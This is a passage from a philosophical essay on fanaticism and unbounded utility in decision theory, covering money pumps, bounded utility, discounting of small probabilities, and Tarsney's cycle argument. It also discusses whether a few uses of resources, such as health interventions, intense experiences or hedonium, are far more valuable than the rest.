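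Ord instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite values. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers represents each hyperreal, and 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. To value the game, Ord adds up the contributions of its prizes in order of size. Prizes up to $1 contribute 0, those up to $2 or $3 contribute 1, and those up to $4, $5, $6 or $7 contribute 2. The totals 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, … are the base-2 logarithms of 1, 2, 3, …, rounded down, so the game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. A 50% chance to play is worth exactly half as much.

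This value is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, so it conflicts with the continuity axiom. If some outcome were worth ω, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would be better than playing the game for certain. So no gamble with ordinary probabilities between that outcome and nothing would be exactly as good as the game. Ord would either drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities. He thinks both options are reasonable because some prospects seem infinitely better than others.

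The method has two unresolved problems. First, adding up the same contributions flip by flip gives ω instead of its logarithm. Second, doubling every prize should double the value, but adding the contributions in order of prize size gives an answer that is 2 too low. Ord suggests that adding up the results by probability, from worst to best, might solve the second problem.

Russell and Isaacs have a more basic objection to any such number. A guaranteed outcome exactly as good as the game would have to be better than every finite payoff, because the game is. But the game always pays a finite amount, so the guaranteed outcome would be certain to beat it and would therefore be better than the game. No outcome could be exactly as good as the game, even if its value is a hyperreal. Ord accepts that someone who traded a guaranteed outcome worth log₂ ω for a ticket would be certain to regret it.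 He also notes that the game is worth more than any finite amount, because a version that stops after enough flips has a higher expected value. His best guess is that the principle against making a trade you are certain to regret fails in infinite cases. His numbers allow finer comparisons, but they don't stop the money pump.

Ord's strongest reply is that people who accept a bound to avoid infinite gambles must also change their judgements about finite ones. They can no longer say that one more happy life adds the same value however many others there are. Ord thinks it would be rash to give this up just because a theory of infinite cases is unfinished. He accepts that his approach is fanatical and suggests that the remedy may be to limit what morality demands, so that taking the better gamble is sometimes optional.

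Zachary Goodsell defends unbounded utility by developing a decision theory for it. In *Unbounded Utility* (2023), he defines an outcome's utility by how much a chance of it contributes to a prospect, so one outcome has twice the utility of another if a 1/4 chance of the first contributes as much as a 1/2 chance of the second. He keeps as much of the classical theory as he can, shows that the countable sure-thing principle is inconsistent with unbounded utility, and proves his own axioms consistent. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) presents the result as a desirable decision theory for an ethics without a bound.

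A consistency proof rebuts the charge that unbounded utility is incoherent, and Christiano's contradiction then becomes a reason to reject dominance for infinite mixtures. The proof doesn't rebut the money pump argument, which involves no contradiction. Anyone with fanatical preferences who accepts transitivity and stochastic dominance for infinite gambles can still follow those preferences to a worse result than they could have had. Whether this makes the preferences irrational depends on whether rationality requires non-domination, which a consistency proof can't settle.

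### Whether the bound is on value

If the money pump succeeds, it shows that fanatical preferences are irrational, but not that utility is bounded. Someone could avoid fanaticism by having no preference between a St Petersburg gamble and a sufficiently good guaranteed outcome. The conclusion that some tiny chances are never worth taking, however large the prize, follows only if every pair of prospects must be ranked. Deriving a utility function with an upper limit also requires the ranking to satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory.

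Even then, the argument bounds only the utility function used to rank gambles, not the goodness of outcomes in any other sense. A total utilitarian could hold that doubling the number of happy lives always makes an outcome exactly twice as good, while using a bounded utility function to choose between risky options. Alternatively, *Exceeding Expectations* leaves total value unbounded and replaces expected value with stochastic dominance as the general rule for choice. That rule often lets people decline the St Petersburg game even though its expected value is infinite.

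The conclusion is different for anyone who takes the scale of value from gambles, as *No Easy Eutopia* does. On that scale, values are whatever numbers make expected value rank prospects correctly, so a bound on utility is a bound on value. But this ranks prospects by how morally good they are, while the money pump concerns what a rational person would choose. Connecting the two requires assuming that always choosing the morally better gamble can't be irrational. Someone could resist that assumption by adopting Ord's suggestion that people may sometimes choose the worse option. Christiano's theorem doesn't require it, since the theorem's own assumptions can describe betterness directly, but the theorem depends on a dominance principle for infinite mixtures that defenders of unbounded value already have reason to reject.

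The argument also leaves the height of the bound open. Suppose the utility of x happy lives is x/(1 + x/10⁶⁰), which avoids the money pump because it never reaches 10⁶⁰. Doubling the number of lives from 10⁵², Bostrom's 2013 figure for simulated people across the accessible universe, still multiplies utility by 1.99999998. Among futures of up to 10⁵² lives, someone with this function would therefore choose almost exactly as a linear view recommends. They would also give up one certain life for a gamble with any chance of success above about one in 10⁶⁰, if the prize were large enough. The money pump therefore doesn't support MacAskill's common-sense thought that a flourishing solar system is already more than halfway to the bound.

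## What it costs to limit the weight of extreme outcomes

Someone can reject fanaticism and still think there is no limit to how good the world could be. They might weigh risks with a bounded utility function or ignore very small probabilities. Both make the simplest long shots less attractive, but both have drawbacks.

### Bounded utility

One simple function gives an outcome of value v the utility 1 − e^(−v/k), where k is a positive number that determines how quickly the curve flattens. Utility is almost proportional to value when v is far below k. If v is a thousandth of k, doubling v multiplies utility by 1.999. When v is well above k, the curve is nearly flat, and utility never reaches 1.

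Suppose someone has v for certain and could exchange it for a gamble that has a probability p of leaving them with nothing and otherwise gives them a prize. The prize has a utility below 1 however large it is, so the gamble's expected utility is below 1 − p. The certain outcome has a utility of 1 − e^(−v/k). So if p is at least e^(−v/k), no prize is large enough to make the gamble better than keeping v.

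| Certain value | Utility | Smallest risk of losing everything that no gain can justify |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0.63 | 37% |
| 2k | 0.86 | 14% |
| 5k | 0.993 | 1 in 148 |
| 10k | 0.99995 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20k | 0.999999998 | 1 in 485 million |

Someone with 10k for certain would therefore refuse a 1 in 22,000 risk of losing it, whatever they stood to gain. Beckstead and Thomas describe this as risk aversion about value itself, and they think it becomes implausible even when no probability is small. In their example, one option gives 10 billion happy years of life if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If k is the value of 100 million happy years, the extra years add less than 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to the utility of heads. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good,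 the extra second subtracts about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the utility of tails, which outweighs the gain from the extra years.

They also build a case against timidity from steps that are hard to refuse. One plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The second seems clearly better, because it is 99 times as likely to save ten times as many people as to save one fewer. After 1,000 such steps, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who prefers the original plan to this one must refuse at least one step or give up transitivity.

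A bound also doesn't rule out all long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was excellent too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Suppose the past was worth 20k if the records are right and nothing if they are false, and the chance that they are false is one in a thousand. A small benefit today adds 485 million times as much utility if the records are false as it does if they are right. An act that helps one person if the records are false, and otherwise no one, is then better than an act that helps 400,000 people if the records are right, and otherwise no one.

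The function 1 − e^(−v/k) has no lower bound, so anyone who uses it is still fanatical about losses. They could avoid this by making the curve for losses a mirror image of the curve for gains. But they would then prefer a gamble to a certain loss of 10k, even if the gamble gave them only a 1 in 22,000 chance of losing nothing and otherwise led to a loss a trillion times as large.

Bounded utility also conflicts with the interests of the people affected. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows that combining it with the total view sometimes favours a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some. Suppose k is 10 units of welfare and a choice affects only Alice. She can have a welfare of 10 for certain, or an even chance of 21 or 0. If higher expected welfare is better for her, the gamble is better for her, because its expected welfare is 10.5. But the certain outcome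 has a utility of 0.63 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.44, so the theory ranks the gamble lower. With this function, the ranking is the same however many other people exist, provided that their welfare is fixed.

Kosonen argues that the conflict remains even if what is good for Alice already reflects caution about risk. Suppose the same function, with k still 10, measures how good a prospect is for each of ten people. They can each have a welfare of 1 for certain, or one coin flip can decide whether they all get 2.5 or all get 0. The coin flip is better for each person, with an expected utility of 0.11 against 0.095. But applying the function to total welfare gives the coin flip 0.46 and the certain outcome 0.63. The curve is much flatter at a total of 25 than at one person's 2.5, so the theory is more cautious for the group than any member has reason to be. Someone who shares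 Tarsney's doubts about comparing prospects person by person could accept this result. For most utilitarians it is a serious problem, because one of their main arguments for their view is the principle that whatever is better for everyone is better overall.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A cautious person could instead change how much weight probabilities get. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets people give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. But, as Beckstead and Thomas note, this doesn't prevent fanaticism if utility is unbounded. Someone who squares the probability of winning treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion, so a prize more than a trillion times as good as the sure alternative still justifies the gamble. To reject every such gamble, they must give sufficiently small probabilities no weight, except perhaps to break ties. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested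 treating them as zero in a letter of 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of the idea.

*Outcome discounting* ignores any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. However, an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Ten more happy years might have a probability of 50%, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable. If every outcome falls below the threshold, outcome discounting leaves nothing to evaluate.

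A relative threshold avoids that problem, but it can still favour a plainly worse option. Suppose we ignore every outcome at least 1,000 times less probable than the most probable one. A blue ticket pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing on tails. A red ticket pays a random whole number from 101 to 1,100 on heads and nothing on tails. Each of the red ticket's prizes has a probability of 1 in 2,000, which is 1,000 times less than its chance of paying nothing. We therefore ignore all of them and choose the blue ticket, although the red one pays more on heads and the same on tails. A rule against choosing dominated options would correct this, but if the red ticket lost a penny on tails, it would no longer dominate the blue one and the rule wouldn't apply.

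*State discounting* ignores improbable states of the world. It gives the right answer about the tickets if "heads" is a single state, but the wrong one if each combination of heads and a prize number is a separate state, even though the tickets are the same. State discounting can violate dominance even when the division into states isn't in question. If one option is better than another in one very improbable state and equally good in all the others, it is better overall, but someone who ignores that state ranks the options equally.

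A more promising method, *tail discounting*, arranges a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends, such as the worst and best 0.01%, except to break ties. Dividing states or outcomes more finely makes no difference, and with the tie-breaking rule it respects stochastic dominance. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that it makes the threshold far too important. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one happy life. And a chance slightly above the threshold can still be better than any guaranteed good, if the prize is large enough.

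Tail discounting also violates the independence axiom, which makes its followers vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose Mia uses a threshold of 1% and can win something only if a fair coin lands heads. She will then choose between a certain payoff of 1 and a 2% chance of 1,000. After heads she will take the 2% chance, because ignoring the best 1% still leaves about a 1% chance of 1,000. But before the flip, that plan gives her only a 1% chance of 1,000, which she ignores. She would rather plan to take the certain payoff, but she knows she won't follow through. So she accepts a contract that gives her 0.9 on heads and removes the later choice, although she could have had 1 on heads by waiting and taking the certain payoff.

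Kosonen considers money pumps of this kind a difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities. This one requires only a coin and a small lottery, whereas the money pump for fanatics requires gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. People who maximize the expectation of a bounded utility function avoid both.

### Small changes to large probabilities

Even if these drawbacks are acceptable, Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that neither method prevents fanatical choices in the cases that matter most. The usual examples compare a certain good with a tiny chance of a much greater one. In practice, the great good usually has a substantial probability already, and the choice changes that probability only slightly. A voter's favourite candidate may have a 50% chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Humanity likewise has a reasonable chance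 of surviving the century whatever any one donor does.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and survival would lead to 10¹⁷ more lives. A donor can lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, which is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Ignoring the best and worst 0.01% of outcomes makes almost no difference, because both extinction and survival are much more likely than that. A tail discounter who values lives linearly would still prefer this reduction to saving 99 million lives for certain.

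Bounded utility fails for a different reason. If humanity will probably flourish, a guaranteed benefit will probably go to a world already near the bound, where it adds almost nothing. Suppose k is the value of a trillion lives, a surviving civilisation is worth 20k, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of extinction is 1%. Saving 1,000 lives for certain adds about 10⁻⁹ to utility if humanity goes extinct and practically nothing if it survives, so the expected gain is about 10⁻¹¹. Lowering the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 billion is therefore better. Under expected value, the reduction would have to be more than one in 20 billion, so in this case bounded utility gives the tiny change in risk five times as much weight as expected value does.

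### Why a general refusal leads in a circle

Someone might want a rule that covers these cases too. Under such a rule, there is some benefit and some small probability such that guaranteeing the benefit is better than shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whatever the two outcomes are. Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences.

To keep the example short, suppose a woman applies the rule to shifts of up to 25%, and the benefit is saving 1,000 lives. The four states are equally likely, and each number is how many times the world has received the benefit.

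| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| A again | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each step down a row adds one benefit in every state, then removes four benefits from a single state. The first change is a guaranteed improvement, but the second moves 25% of the probability to a much worse outcome. By her rule, B is better than A, C better than B, D better than C, and A better than D.

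If she applied the rule only to shifts of up to one in a million, the same construction would need a million states and a million steps. It assumes only that any world could be better and doesn't need numerical values for the outcomes, so it applies to both bounded utility and tail discounting. Since neither produces circular preferences, each must sometimes break the rule by favouring the small shift.

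The main way to limit the weight of extreme outcomes is to treat all sufficiently good worlds as equally good when weighing risks. For example, utility might reach its maximum at a trillion long, happy lives and stay there. But then someone would have no reason to prefer a guaranteed two trillion such lives to a guaranteed one trillion, which Tarsney finds implausible.

Another option is to accept the cycle, which is the result of a rule Tarsney describes called *quantile discounting*. The rule compares the worst outcomes of two prospects, then their next worst, and so on up to the best. It favours whichever prospect is better at almost every position, however much worse it is at the rest. In the table, each row is better than the one above it at three of the four positions. Tarsney admits that long cycles are less worrying than short ones, since exploiting someone who ignores shifts below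 10⁻¹⁵ would take at least 10¹⁵ trades. Still, he considers circular preferences too serious a drawback.

### Permitting a range of attitudes

In his 2026 book, Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes to extreme risks and forbids only the two extremes. He rules out full fanaticism because of the money pump with the blue and green coins, and the general refusal because of the cycle. Between these extremes, he allows people to use any bounded utility function that rises with value, or to have *incomplete preferences*, neither preferring one of two prospects nor regarding them as equally good.

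Incomplete preferences let someone turn down long shots without deciding in advance how far to go. Suppose each move in the table costs a small fee, so that someone who went all the way round the cycle would pay four fees and end up back at A. A person with incomplete preferences can begin with no view about whether B is better than A, or C than B. If she pays to exchange A for B, she from then on treats B, even after the fee, as at least as good as A, and she does the same with each later exchange. Once she holds D, she ranks it at least as high as A, so she won't pay to go back.

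Tarsney's view allows people to come closer to fanaticism than to its opposite, though it rules out both extremes. For any finite list of prospects with finite expected values, some permitted bounded utility function ranks them exactly as expected value does. But no permitted preferences agree with the general refusal about all the prospects in the table.

It also gives less guidance than either. It implies that someone who gives up a guaranteed utopia for a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of something better need not be irrational, which many people will find hard to believe. And it depends on rejecting the completeness axiom, since otherwise the money pump argument would require some timidity.

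### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In practice, the permitted attitudes may differ less than they seem. Nobody knows how much value the rest of the universe contains, counting past people and animals and any life on distant planets. As in the Egyptology objection, this uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominate a sure gain. Any theory that respects stochastic dominance, including bounded utility, tail discounting with tie-breaking, and Tarsney's own view, must then favour the long shot.

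The reason is easiest to see for a utility function that is bounded on both sides. If the rest of the universe could have almost any value in a vast range, the world could be almost anywhere on the curve. Averaged over all those positions, each additional life adds about the same utility, unless the stakes are large compared with the range.

Tarsney measures that uncertainty by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the possible values. If the distribution has heavy enough tails, an enormous prize with probability p dominates a sure gain of s when p exceeds roughly s divided by this distance. For example, if the distance is 10¹⁴ lives, a chance of the prize above about 10⁻¹⁴ is enough to beat saving one life for certain. He thinks the real uncertainty is very large, because estimates of the past human population and its welfare could be wrong by billions of lives, and animals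 add much more uncertainty.

Tarsney applies this to a donor with $3,500, about what it costs to save a life through the best health charities. Published estimates imply that the same money could lower the chance of extinction this century by between 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ and 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If survival has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to an astronomically good future, the donation's chance of bringing one about is between 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², a range that includes the threshold of 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing the risk of extinction, since even a 1% credence in the optimistic estimate raises the probability above the threshold.

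When the probability of an extreme outcome is below the threshold, stochastic dominance no longer determines which option to choose, however much is at stake. For example, there is a tiny chance that someone is unknowingly carrying a new disease that could end humanity. Maximizing expected value might require them to wear full protective equipment to work every day, but Tarsney's view permits them not to.

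The argument assumes that value adds up across the universe, that people should care about the total, and that the tails are heavy in both directions. As in the Indus Valley example, the long shot can't strictly dominate if the rest of the universe has a worst possible value. Stochastic dominance would then no longer require a cautious theory to rank the options much as expected value does, though the theory might still do so.

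### Declining to apply the theory

Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the assumption that a theory of choice must cover such cases. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory is a model for a certain range of decisions and can break down outside it, much as physicists don't apply quantum mechanics and general relativity to every problem. People made rational choices long before anyone formalized them. He therefore thinks it is reasonable to disregard the theory when the probabilities are tiny enough and the values large enough. He doesn't say exactly where that point lies because he doubts there is a precise boundary.

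Richard Chappell objects in the comments that abandoning formal theories doesn't avoid the trilemma, because anyone whose dispositions cover all of the devil's trades will still be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel answers that people needn't commit in advance. If someone faced the devil, there might be a most reasonable choice, but the situation would be so unlike anything in their experience that they can't know now which choice that is. They might not even know whether a being who lived for 10⁵⁰⁰ years would still be them.

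This reply resembles Tarsney's defence of incomplete preferences, and it is reasonable for hypothetical offers of unimaginably long lives. It is less helpful for decisions about extinction, because donors and governments already have to divide their money between saving lives now and slightly reducing the risk of extinction, whether or not they use a formal theory.

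## Whether a few uses of resources are far better than the rest

Two civilisations could settle the same galaxies and still create very different amounts of value. One might fill them with machines that feel bliss and do nothing else, and the other with people who make friends and discoveries. The second civilisation may have wasted most of its resources if only conscious experience matters, but the first has if friendship and knowledge matter most. Forethought points out that such disagreements make little practical difference today, because money, education and health improve people's lives on almost any account of well-being. The disagreements would matter much more to a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds.

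The value of a future depends on how many units of resources there are and how much value each unit yields. If value per unit is heavy-tailed, a few uses of resources could be far better than nearly all the others.

### Multiplying and adding

One reason to expect a few uses of resources to be far better than the rest is that many things may have to go right together. In Forethought's toy model, value is the product of five independent random factors between 0 and 1, which could represent things such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. The table compares the product of the five factors with their average.

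| Value of a future | Median | Mean | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the factors | 0.009 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 |
| Average of the factors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The five factors are independent and each has a mean of 0.5, so the mean value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Nearly three quarters of futures are worse than that, because one low factor is enough to make the whole product low. Forethought gives an example with six factors, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. For five factors to have a product of 0.48, each must be about 0.86, or some must be higher to offset any that are lower.

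The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A civilisation wise enough to get one factor right might tend to get the others right too. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, 14% of futures reach 0.48, compared with 0.1% when the factors are independent. The result also depends on factors being able to fall to zero. If each factor lay between 0.5 and 1, the mean value would be 0.24.

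Forethought supports the model with the example of someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression. Their well-being may be closer to that of a median life than to the best lives. This example shows that one flaw can do great damage, but the model implies the much stronger claim that a factor near zero would make the whole life almost worthless.

The toy model has no heavy tail in the strict sense, because value can't exceed 1, but multiplying factors that have no upper limit can produce one. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent quantities of similar size is approximately normal. A product of many such factors is therefore approximately lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. Adding the factors instead gives an approximately normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

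Multiplying two quantities can produce a heavy tail even when neither quantity has one. For example, if two independent quantities each follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that their sum exceeds 100 is about 4 × 10⁻⁴², but the chance that their product does is about one in 85 million.

An upper limit on value matters less when value is the product of many factors. With 25 factors between 0 and 1, the maximum is about 50 billion times the median, and the distribution looks much like a lognormal over most of that range.

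### The cost of doing good

Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all have heavy-tailed distributions, and Forethought expects the same of the value that future civilisations get from resources. Health programmes provide some of the most detailed evidence about value per unit of cost. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) compares estimates for 108 health interventions in developing countries. The estimates use disability-adjusted life years, which are the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with a disability, with the latter multiplied by the disability's severity. Someone who dies five years early after ten years of deafness, with a severity of one third, loses about 8.3 disability-adjusted life years.

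The interventions prevented the loss of between 0.02 and 300 of these years per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best was about 60 times as cost-effective as the median and 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. If every intervention received the same funding, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. Even among interventions for HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups did about 1,400 times as much good per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS.

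Later analyses found similar patterns elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) compares the best 2.5% of interventions with the median and the mean in each of several datasets.

| Interventions | Best 2.5% relative to median | Best 2.5% relative to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (Ord's data) | 52 times | 11 times |
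| Health in developing countries (a later edition) | 38 times | 10 times |
| Public health in the UK | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies with positive effects | 68 times | 16 times |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 times | 20 times |
| Reducing greenhouse gas emissions | 18 times | 8 times |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

If every intervention in Ord's data received equal funding, the best 2.5% would produce about 27% of the benefit, compared with 12% under an exponential distribution. Most of the datasets look closer to lognormal than to normal, but they are too small to distinguish a lognormal from a power law. About 19% of the US social policies did more harm than good, and a few of these did far more harm than the rest.

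The World Health Organization's more recent estimates also vary widely. *Progressive Realisation of Universal Health Coverage in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* covers 479 interventions in South East Asia, and their costs per healthy year of life gained span several orders of magnitude. Only tobacco taxes and cuts in the salt content of manufactured food cost less than $1 per year.

Errors make estimates more spread out than the true values, and the interventions that look best are especially likely to have been overestimated. Suppose that estimates follow a lognormal distribution, that their logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that independent errors account for half the variance of those logarithms. The 2.5% of interventions that look best would then appear 13 times as good as the average but actually be about 4.5 times as good. Development Drums' *Giving what we can* records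 that the source of Ord's data had to correct its figures for deworming. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best measurable interventions in an area are usually only 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. Ord also allowed for error, but noted that if the best intervention were a tenth as good as estimated and the worst were ten times as good, the best would still be 150 times as good as the worst.

The datasets may also leave out some of the best opportunities. They rarely cover research or political advocacy, whose effects are hard to measure in advance, and 80,000 Hours thinks including them would increase the spread by another factor of 2 to 10. Eradicating smallpox cost less than $15 per life saved so far, which is better than anything in Ord's data.

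AidGrade, an organisation that collects studies of development programmes, offers a possible counterexample, because the effects in its data are roughly normally distributed. But its measure counts curing 20% of people of a cold as equal to curing 20% of people of cancer, and it doesn't include costs. Dividing by cost widened the spread in the datasets that 80,000 Hours checked.

That last finding also limits what we can infer from these figures about the far future. Much of the spread comes from differences in how cheaply people can produce a given benefit with present technology and prices. The $40,000 it takes to train a guide dog and its owner in the United States could instead pay for surgery to cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness caused by trachoma. An advanced civilisation would probably already use the cheapest way of producing whatever it wanted. It could still want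 the wrong things, but comparing ways to produce healthy years gives little evidence about how much the value of different aims varies. The best opportunities, such as eradicating smallpox, can also run out, whereas a use of resources has to work on a vast scale to determine the value of a settled universe.

### The intensity of experience

Experiences are more relevant to the question, because most moral views treat them as valuable for their own sake. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If he meant this literally and the bliss lasted ten seconds, it was over 30 million times as good per second as ordinary life. Forethought doubts that either man would have made the trade he described.

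In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that people's most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as their mildest. In 2019 they ran an online survey that asked people to recall their two most intense experiences of each kind and say how many times as intense the first was as the second. They received 110 responses, discarded 13 that seemed to come from bots or unserious respondents, and ended up with 77 clear answers for each kind.

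The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. A quarter of respondents gave a ratio of at least 3.5 for pleasure, and a quarter gave at least 5 for pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note that about six more doublings would cover a hundredfold range. But the ratio need not stay the same from one step to the next, and in samples from a heavy-tailed distribution it usually shrinks further down the ranking.

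If the intensities of someone's experiences follow a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the chance that the highest is more than r times the second highest is r^(−a), however many experiences they have had. A median ratio of 2 means that a is 1, so a quarter of people should report a ratio of at least 4, which is close to what the survey found. If intensities instead followed an exponential distribution, the most intense of 1,000 experiences would typically be only about 1.1 times as intense as the next.

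If the answers are accurate ratios, they imply a very heavy tail, perhaps one too heavy to believe. With a Pareto exponent of 1, the most intense of 1,000 experiences would typically be about 700 times as intense as the median one.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations, in which a lognormal distribution of experiences matched the answers about pleasure better than a normal one did. But they rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so they tested the shape of the distribution, not the size of the ratios. A single response of 99, the largest, set the scale for all the others.

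There are good reasons to doubt that respondents reported true ratios. They also rated their experiences from 0 to 10, and the median scores for the two worst pains were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of only 1.2. For pleasure, 31 of the 97 serious respondents gave ratios that made no literal sense or conflicted with their own scores. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that because the scale stops at 10, people give similar high scores to very different experiences. Another explanation is that people say "twice as intense" when they just mean "much more intense".

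It's also unclear what a true ratio would be. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a thought experiment in which someone's pain rises very gradually from nothing, and its intensity is the number of increases the person notices. But suppose people notice a change only when some underlying quantity, such as activity in the nervous system, rises by 5%. Raising it from 1 unit to 100 then takes about 94 noticeable steps, and raising it from 1 to 10,000 takes about 189. The stronger pain is 100 times as intense measured in units but only twice as intense measured in steps. If the underlying quantity were lognormal, the number of steps would be roughly normal, so the same experiences would have a heavy tail when measured in units and a light tail when measured in steps.

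Trade-offs could help to measure how valuable experiences are, which is what matters here. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest asking how many fairly pleasant days people would swap for dull ones to have one more day as good as their best. If someone would swap at most 100, the extra day adds about as much value for them as making 100 dull days fairly pleasant. Such answers would be better evidence than remembered intensities, though people might still misjudge experiences they barely remember or have never had.

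There may also be an upper limit on how intensely a mind can feel. Neurons need time to recover after firing, which limits how active a brain can be. Intense feelings probably use energy, so evolution would tend to favor feelings no stronger than necessary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the limit might be very high, and that a brain able to combine many separate sources of pleasure or pain needs capacity for the rare occasions when they all occur at once. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes some Epicurean views that set a much lower limit, on which pleasure can't rise above the complete absence of pain.

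### The most value per unit of energy

A limit on how good one mind's experience can be doesn't limit how many such minds a civilisation can produce with a given amount of resources. In 2012 Carl Shulman considered computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and named it *hedonium*. Nobody has built it or knows how to. *Illusionists should try to build hedonium* describes it as a mind with only what happiness requires, made with as few resources as possible.

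Forethought extends the idea beyond pleasure. On a linear view, a civilisation creates the most value by finding the arrangement that yields the most value per unit of resources and repeating it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a very long history, or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. Forethought thinks two different arrangements are unlikely to tie for best.

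Whether future people are biological or simulated could make an enormous difference to how much value the universe's resources produce. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support 10³² biological lives or 10⁵² simulated ones. If a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one, filling the universe with simulated people would produce 10²⁰ times as much value. It would produce none if simulated people aren't conscious and only conscious lives matter. No survey of health programmes or human experiences suggests a gap nearly as large, but this gap depends on the unresolved question of whether simulated people would be conscious.

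Knutsson (2017) doubts that "the most pleasure per unit of energy" has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without knowing what counts as a unit of each. Counting noticeable differences would provide a unit, but hardware designed to produce as many of them as possible might not feel anything we would recognise as great pleasure. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends a single scale, on which pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension of experience. Even if that is right, engineers would still need to know where on the scale a given piece of hardware was.

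Knutsson also points out that producing the most intense pleasure need not produce the most pleasure in total. A computer might produce more pleasure by running many mildly happy minds than by running one ecstatic mind. So even if human experiences vary enormously in intensity, that doesn't show which arrangement would produce the most value per unit of resources.

Even if one arrangement is best, the others may not be far worse. If value per unit were the average of the five factors in the toy model, the best possible arrangement would be worth 1 and the median one 0.5. Forethought adds that the vast majority of possible uses of resources are worth essentially nothing. This is plausible, since most ways of arranging matter produce nothing like a mind, but civilisations don't choose arrangements at random, so the important comparison is between the best use and the uses people would actually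 choose. If we are unsure whether value per unit has a heavy tail, that alone gives its expected distribution a heavy tail. This makes very good uses worth looking for, but doesn't make it likely that they exist.

### Several kinds of good

Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for people in itself. Pluralists think that several things are, such as knowledge and friendship, and Pummer (2017) notes that most pluralists include pleasure. Pluralism may make many uses of resources about equally good, depending on how the different goods combine.

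Suppose a community can spend its resources on three goods. The table shows what share of the maximum value it achieves if it spends 80% on one good and 10% on each of the others, or if it spends everything on one.

| How the goods combine | 80%, 10% and 10% | Everything on one good |
|---|---|---|
| Added, with equal value per unit | 100% | 100% |
| Added, with diminishing returns to each (square roots) | 88% | 58% |
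| Multiplied together | 22% | 0% |

The diminishing returns here apply within each community, so if a civilisation repeated the best mixture in every community, total value would still grow in proportion to its resources. If the values of the goods are simply added together, every division of resources is equally good only if the goods are equally valuable per unit. If one good were worth ten times as much per unit as the others, the best plan would be to produce only that good. A community that spent 80% on one of the less valuable goods and 10% on each of the other two would achieve only 19% of the maximum.

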